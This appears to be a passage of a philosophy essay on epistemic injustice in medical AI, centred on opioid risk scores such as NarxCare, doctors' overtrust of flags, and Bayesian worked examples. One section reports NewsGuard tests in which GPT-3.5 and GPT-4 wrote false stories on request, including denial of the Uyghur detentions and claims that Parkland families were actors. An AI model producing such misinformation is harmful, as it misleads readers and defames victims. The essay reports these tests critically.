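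In this example, the female doctor can lose out even if nobody overrates the AI. Prejudice against her determines who is passed over, and the AI is an alternative that makes it easy to do without her. The two doctors and the AI are competing to be chosen, which is not quite the same as competing for credibility, because a patient could think equally well of all three and still have to choose one. The argument therefore shows that a machine can take away a human adviser's influence even if nobody thinks less of her as a source.

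Malone and colleagues worry about experts who keep their jobs but can act only when the system agrees with them. Their remedy is adversarial collaboration, which they adapt from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's proposal for scientists with opposing theories. The doctor makes the diagnosis, and the AI, rather than making its own, looks for counterevidence, suggests other explanations of the symptoms or makes the best case for a different answer. After a few rounds the doctor decides, so the patient never has to choose between rival recommendations.

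They think the adversarial design suits decisions where less is at stake, such as a DJ's playlist or a shift rota, and decisions where the human has information the system lacks, such as what a patient values. But when a doctor is judging whether a tumour is cancerous, getting the right answer matters more than the doctor's standing, and an ordinary second opinion from the AI may be better.

The design does little for someone like Kathryn, because it protects the expert's authority and she is not the expert. It could help her if the system had to display reasons for her doctor to question his suspicion, such as how often its own flags are wrong. But a doctor who trusts the system's verdicts too much may also trust its counterarguments too much. If he already believes the patient, those counterarguments might lead him to doubt her.

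### A patient's denial against a flag

Patients usually face the doctor as well as the machine. Byrnes and Spear (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, call this a "two against one" scenario. They argue that people already sometimes trust clinicians too much, and that automation bias adds the system's authority to the clinician's. They worry more about broad judgments on the course of a patient's care than about narrow tasks such as reading scans.

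In a hypothetical clinic, 5% of patients misuse opioids, and a test flags 90% of those who do and 10% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 patients, it will flag 450 of the 500 misusers and 950 of the other 9,500, so about 32% of flagged patients are misusing opioids.

A flagged patient tells her doctor that she does not misuse opioids. Suppose 98% of patients who don't misuse them would say this, and so would 70% of those who do. The flagged patients would then give 931 true denials and 315 false ones, so the probability that she is misusing opioids falls to about 25%. It doesn't fall further because most misusers would also deny it.

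Her doctor, however, thinks the flag means a 90% chance of misuse, which is an easy mistake when a test gives the right result for 90% of patients. He then correctly treats her denial as 1.4 times as likely to come from someone who does not misuse opioids as from someone who does. That lowers his estimate to about 87%. He therefore thinks there is a 13% chance that she is telling the truth, when the evidence supports 75%.

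The calculation assumes that the flag and the denial are independent given the truth, so that flagged misusers, for example, are just as likely to deny misuse as unflagged ones. But in practice, misusers who are good at hiding it might both escape the flag and deny everything, in which case flagged misusers would deny misuse less than 70% of the time. A flagged patient's denial would then be better evidence than the example assumes, and the doctor's error would be even larger.

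Suppose an AI system flags a patient for opioid misuse and she tells her doctor that the flag is wrong. The doctor knows how often patients tell the truth about opioids and gives her word the weight it deserves. He disbelieves her only because he overrates the flag. Credibility excess toward a machine can therefore cause a hearer to disbelieve a speaker even when he doesn't underrate her as a source.

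One could argue that the patient does suffer a credibility deficit, since the doctor thinks her statement is far less likely to be true than he should. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), which models testimony with Bayes' rule, identifies two notions of credibility in this debate and argues that whether credibility is scarce depends on which one people mean. If credibility is the weight a hearer gives to someone's word, the doctor could correct his view of the flag without changing the patient's credibility. If it is how likely he finally thinks her statement is, then any increase in the probability he assigns to misuse lowers her credibility by the same amount. The patient loses under both definitions, but her loss is a credibility deficit only under the second.

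A smaller excess would not have turned the doctor against her. If he had read the flag as a 40% chance of misuse, he would have ended at about 32%, somewhat too suspicious but still thinking that she was probably telling the truth. Only a reading above about 58% would have left him thinking misuse more likely than not. In a clinic where half the patients misused opioids, a flag really would mean a 90% chance of misuse. The same doctor would then be right to end near 87%, and a truthful patient who was flagged would have been unlucky.

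"Two against one" can also mislead when both sources rely on the same evidence. Suppose the doctor suspects misuse only because of the flag, and a colleague who knows about both treats the doctor's suspicion as a second, independent positive test of the same quality. Before hearing from the patient, the colleague will put the chance of misuse at about 81%, although the evidence still supports only 32%. The colleague may give each source the weight it deserves on its own, but the excess comes from counting the flag twice.

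Whittaker (2018), in *Adjust Both*, makes a similar point about Tom Robinson's trial. Suppose the evidence entitles Robinson to 30 points of credibility and Mayella's father, Mr Ewell, to 10, but a biased juror gives Robinson 20 and Ewell 35. Fricker advises hearers to correct for prejudice by raising the credibility they give the speaker. If the juror does this, Robinson gets his 30 points, but Ewell still has 35 and the juror still votes to convict. Whittaker concludes that hearers sometimes have to lower an excess as well as raise a deficit. She leaves open what to say about cases with no initial deficit, such as the flagged patient's.

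Trusting this patient more to compensate would not be a good way to help her either. To lower his estimate that she misuses opioids from 90% to the correct 25%, the doctor would have to treat her denial as about 27 times as likely from someone who does not misuse opioids as from someone who does, when the true figure is 1.4. He would then be far too easily persuaded by the next unflagged patient who denied misuse.

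## Whether the loss is a testimonial injustice

A doctor can disbelieve a patient because he trusts a machine's flag too much. On Fricker's definition, this is a testimonial injustice only if the patient suffers a credibility deficit and the doctor's prejudice causes it. Kathryn's case is a good test of both conditions because philosophers have examined it more closely than any other case of this kind.

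### The opioid score

Kathryn has endometriosis, which gives her severe abdominal pain that oral opioids had mostly kept under control. The hospital gave her opioids when she came in, but discharged her a couple of days later, citing "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist stopped treating her and pharmacies turned her away. She later worked out that the system had counted her sick pets' prescriptions for strong medicines as hers, but even then she could not get her record cleared.

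The score came from NarxCare, the dominant such system in the United States. Its maker, Bamboo Health, does not disclose how it calculates the scores. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) draws on work by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva to list some of the inputs: how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers she has, how she pays, and whether she has a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. Long journeys and many prescribers can be signs of "doctor shopping", or collecting drugs from several doctors. But people in rural areas also travel a long way, and very ill people see many specialists. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) cites a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for doctor shopping had cancer.

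Bamboo Health says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them, and that nobody should refuse medication because of a score alone. But doctors who prescribe opioids to a flagged patient risk a reputation for overprescribing and could even lose their licence, which gives them reason to refuse based on the score alone.

To explain how the score silences patients, Pozzi uses Fricker's idea of a marker of trustworthiness, a feature that hearers use to decide whether to trust a speaker, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Doctors need such markers most when they have little evidence except the patient's word, as with chronic pain. Pozzi argues that they now use the risk score as one.

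If she is right, the patient loses more than the flagged patient in the earlier example, whose doctor was wrong only about the flag. A doctor who uses the score as a marker of trustworthiness also gives the patient's word less weight than it deserves, which is a credibility deficit in Fricker's sense. He counts the flag twice, as evidence of misuse and as a reason to ignore the denial. Ignoring the denial may be the smaller mistake, though. In the earlier example, it would have raised the correct estimate by only about 7 percentage points, far less than overrating the flag did.

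Pozzi supports her account with interviews that Hildebran and colleagues conducted with clinicians. One called it "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the monitoring report secret from patients as far as possible. A patient who doesn't know about a report cannot correct it. Another described fetching the report and confronting patients who seemed to be lying. These patients could reply, but only after the clinician had begun to doubt them. Leichtling and colleagues found that clinicians who saw a worrying report on a new patient declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable.

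These studies date from 2014 to 2017 and concern prescription monitoring programmes, which began in the 1990s as simple databases. A worrying report might only list many recent opioid prescriptions. A doctor who believes that list over a patient's denial is trusting a record rather than a machine's prediction, and may be giving the record the credibility it deserves. The interviews are better evidence that doctors sometimes end the conversation early than that they overrate a risk score.

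### The commentaries and Pozzi's reply

In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns objects that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms apply to human doctors too. Nobody can inspect a doctor's biases as they were on a particular day, but a sufficiently transparent system would allow such inspection and could help correct biases. He concedes that current opioid scores may not be rigorous enough. His argument therefore supports building a better system, and Pozzi could accept it without withdrawing anything she says about NarxCare.

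In *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice in medical machine learning*, Ferlito and De Proost (2023) respond to Pozzi's admission that she offers no solutions. They recommend Ubuntu, a southern African concept that emphasises close connections between people, as a way to encourage community involvement and forward-looking responsibility.

Pozzi replied to two other critics in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023). Gillett had argued that Pozzi idealises ordinary medicine and that injustice involving a score is not very different from injustice without one. Pozzi agrees that ordinary medicine is full of epistemic injustice, but thinks a scoring system spreads errors more widely and makes them harder to contest. If one doctor is prejudiced, a colleague may notice and overrule him. Kathryn's score affected her treatment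 at the hospital and at pharmacies, and she could not get it changed.

Nguyen argued that the central problem is automation bias. If so, the remedy would be to train doctors in the limits of these systems. Pozzi replies that even a doctor with a critical attitude would find it extremely hard to go against the score. She says the law requires doctors to observe the system's recommendations. This is a stronger claim than the one in her original article, which reported that 13 states required health workers to *consult* the records. But doctors can be under real pressure to follow the score even without a legal duty to do so. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio quote clinicians who worry that fear of criminal liability will conflict with their best judgment.

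This reply creates a problem for the argument about credibility excess. Suppose a doctor believes Kathryn and thinks the score is worthless, but still refuses her opioids because he is afraid of losing his licence. As Pozzi says, training him would not help. But he has not given the score too much credibility or Kathryn too little, so he has not done her a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. If anyone has overrated the score, it is the legislators and regulators who put him in this position.

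### A parole score and false stories

The same uncertainty arises in a parole case that Symons and Alvarado discuss, involving COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict whether someone will reoffend. According to the summary by Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, a prisoner was wrongly denied parole because of the program and stayed in prison even after giving evidence to the people supervising his case. He had trouble contesting the result because nobody would explain how the program worked.

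The officials may have trusted the score more than his evidence, or they may have believed him and had no way to correct the score. Only the first case is a credibility excess. Symons and Alvarado can more easily treat both cases as unjust, because they think epistemic injustice depends partly on the person's subordinate social position, and a prisoner is certainly in one.

By Kay and colleagues' definition, testimonial injustice in the algorithmic setting "requires a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm". People have to believe the story that the technology spreads instead of believing the people it discredits. Kay and colleagues are mainly concerned with generative AI, which can pick up prejudices from its training data and repeat them to a very large audience.

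Their main evidence comes from NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation. In January 2023 it gave GPT-3.5 100 prompts based on known false stories, and the model produced the false story in response to 80 of them. In March GPT-4 did so for all 100. One of the resulting texts denied the mass detention of Uyghurs in China, and another claimed that grieving families of the 2018 Parkland school shooting victims were actors.

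These tests show what two models from 2023 would write on request, but not that anyone believed it, so the credibility excess that Kay and colleagues require is missing. Someone who asks for propaganda presumably knows what he is getting. Kay and colleagues call the NewsGuard study a simulation rather than an authentic case of epistemic injustice. They also cite research in which AI-generated propaganda was as persuasive as articles by professional propagandists. That research is closer to what they need, but a reader who thinks a person wrote the text is giving too much credibility to an imagined human author and may have no opinion about AI at all.

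### Prejudice

Even if Kathryn's doctor overrated the score and underrated her, he may not have been prejudiced against her. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, argues that anyone who alleges testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense has to show that prejudice caused the disbelief. Researchers have found plenty of automation bias among clinicians, but that doesn't establish prejudice, because a doctor who accepts every output, whoever the patient is, may simply think too highly of software. Fricker doesn't count such an innocent or careless error as testimonial injustice.

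One reply is that the prejudice is in the output. If the police watch some racial groups more closely than others, a score based partly on criminal records tends to be higher for members of those groups. A doctor can then treat them unfairly without sharing anyone's prejudice. But Fricker's definition concerns the *hearer's* prejudice. Like Solomon before he went to university, a doctor who trusts a biased score in good faith is mistaken but isn't resisting evidence. The reply also doesn't explain Kathryn's case, since the known error in her score came from her pets' prescriptions.

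Another possibility is that the doctor was already prejudiced. People who ask for opioids are often suspected of addiction, and Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain and undertreat black patients. A doctor might immediately accept a high score for a patient he already distrusts but question the same score for one he considers respectable. This would satisfy Fricker's definition as it stands. Researchers could test for such prejudice by showing doctors identical scores and denials for patients who differ only in race or sex. According to Hummel, there has been little systematic research on whether prejudice is why clinicians discount testimony.

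Pozzi also argues that the wrong is structural. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that an institution can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to. This account fits Kathryn's case best, because she found the mistake and still could not get it corrected. But it replaces Fricker's prejudice condition, so something else has to distinguish injustice from bad luck, since every imperfect test will sometimes count against a truthful patient. The chance to contest the result seems a good way to distinguish them. A patient who can see her score, point out the mistake and have it fixed has been unlucky, but if she can prove the mistake and nobody will fix it, she has a complaint against the people who run the system.

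Malone and colleagues stay closer to Fricker. They call the loss of trust a harm, which becomes an injustice only when identity prejudice determines who suffers it. By that standard, a system that displaced male and female doctors equally would harm both, but if only the women lost patients' trust because of sexism, that would be an injustice.

Hummel accepts that NarxCare causes epistemic injustice because it is inaccurate. He cites a validation study of one component of the score, which found that patients whom the component wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is good evidence that doctors who rely on the score will give some patients too little credibility, but it is not evidence of prejudice, so Hummel does not meet the requirement he sets for everyone else.

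He also considers what would follow if a score were extremely accurate. Patients might then have no relevant knowledge to add, and ignoring them would not be an injustice, just as it is not an injustice that airline passengers have no say in how to fly the plane. This is plausible for predictions about who will become addicted, since patients are not experts on that, but less so when the question is whether a patient has already misused drugs. She generally knows the answer, however accurate the score is, and the doctor has to work out whether she is being honest.

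### Whether the machine has to be a testifier

Many philosophers think a machine cannot testify, because it does not assert anything or take responsibility for its output. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed, as a middle position, that devices can sometimes produce "quasi-testimony". Quasi-testimony can serve many of the same purposes as testimony, but it differs in important ways. For example, a human testifier has moral worth, unlike a device.

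The argument about credibility excess may not need to settle whether the system is a testifier or an instrument. People can overestimate the reliability of a thermometer as well as that of a witness. Kathryn, the person who may have suffered an injustice, certainly did testify. If her doctor disbelieved her without good reason, it makes little difference to her which of the two he was relying on. Pozzi takes no position on whether machine learning systems have any agency.

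It matters more when the machine is the listener. De Proost and Pozzi (2023), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, worry about chatbots used in psychotherapy. A clinician who takes over from a chatbot may believe its assessment over the patient's account, which would be much like Kathryn's case. They also worry that patients will feel unheard when the chatbot misunderstands them. Calling that a testimonial injustice by the chatbot assumes that it can judge a speaker's credibility and be prejudiced against her. Without that assumption, it is better to say that the chatbot works badly and to ask whether the people who offered it to patients have wronged them. De Proost and Pozzi describe these as possible harms and note that few such tools have been tested.

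### When people believe AI or its users too little

Other philosophers worry about the opposite error, giving too little credibility. Petruzella (2026) argues that people discount an AI system's reports about its inner states because of the category it belongs to. Sahebi and Formosa argue that people can be unfairly distrusted for using AI to communicate. Neither claim conflicts with the argument about excess, because how much credibility a source deserves depends on the subject. Someone could trust a chatbot too much about a drug dose and too little about its own inner states.

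Whether the second is a credibility deficit depends on the evidence. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they had feelings. That is a good reason to give such reports little weight. A hearer who refused to consider any further evidence would be harder to defend, and would start to resemble Solomon at university. But even that hearer would commit a testimonial injustice only if the system were a knower that could be wronged. Unlike Kathryn's case, this one can't be settled without asking what kind of thing the machine is.

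Sahebi and Formosa's argument is easier to fit into Fricker's theory because the people affected are human. Suppose a patient writes a complaint to a hospital in her second language and uses a chatbot to improve her grammar. If the staff dismiss the complaint because it sounds like AI, they disbelieve her for a reason that has little to do with whether it is true. The same staff might also overrate her opioid score, in which case she would lose credibility both because they trust AI too much and because they trust it too little.

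Distrust of AI can even hurt people who have not used it. Kay and colleagues describe a congressional candidate in Missouri who claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder by police was a deepfake. As fake videos become more convincing, it becomes easier to dismiss real ones.

### Human control of medical AI

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that doctors and patients cannot properly control medical AI without epistemic justice. They use a theory that says human control is meaningful only if two conditions hold. The whole system, including the people and rules around the software, must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, and at least one of those people must understand what the software can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio concentrate on the first condition. Patients are among the people involved, and the system cannot respond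 to their reasons if nobody takes in what they say.

This can happen in several ways. A doctor may treat a patient as a source of test results and scans rather than as someone who can tell him things. A patient whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence and become less able to explain herself. Or she may be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects them not to understand or care, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. In that case the doctor has no statement to disbelieve, so a study only of how doctors respond to patients' claims would miss it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think NarxCare is likely to have these effects on patients' confidence and openness, but they infer this from how clinicians communicate and do not measure it.

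They also doubt that involving patients in the design of these systems would be enough. Designers can consult patients and still ignore whatever does not fit their own idea of the problem.

Hummel denies that human control always requires epistemic justice. He thinks other medical values could sometimes outweigh justice, so some epistemic injustice might be acceptable overall. This is possible, but outweighing a patient's reasons is different from never hearing them. A doctor could listen to Kathryn and still decide that opioids were too dangerous for her. A doctor who stopped listening when he saw her score would be unlikely to find out that some of the prescriptions were for her pets.
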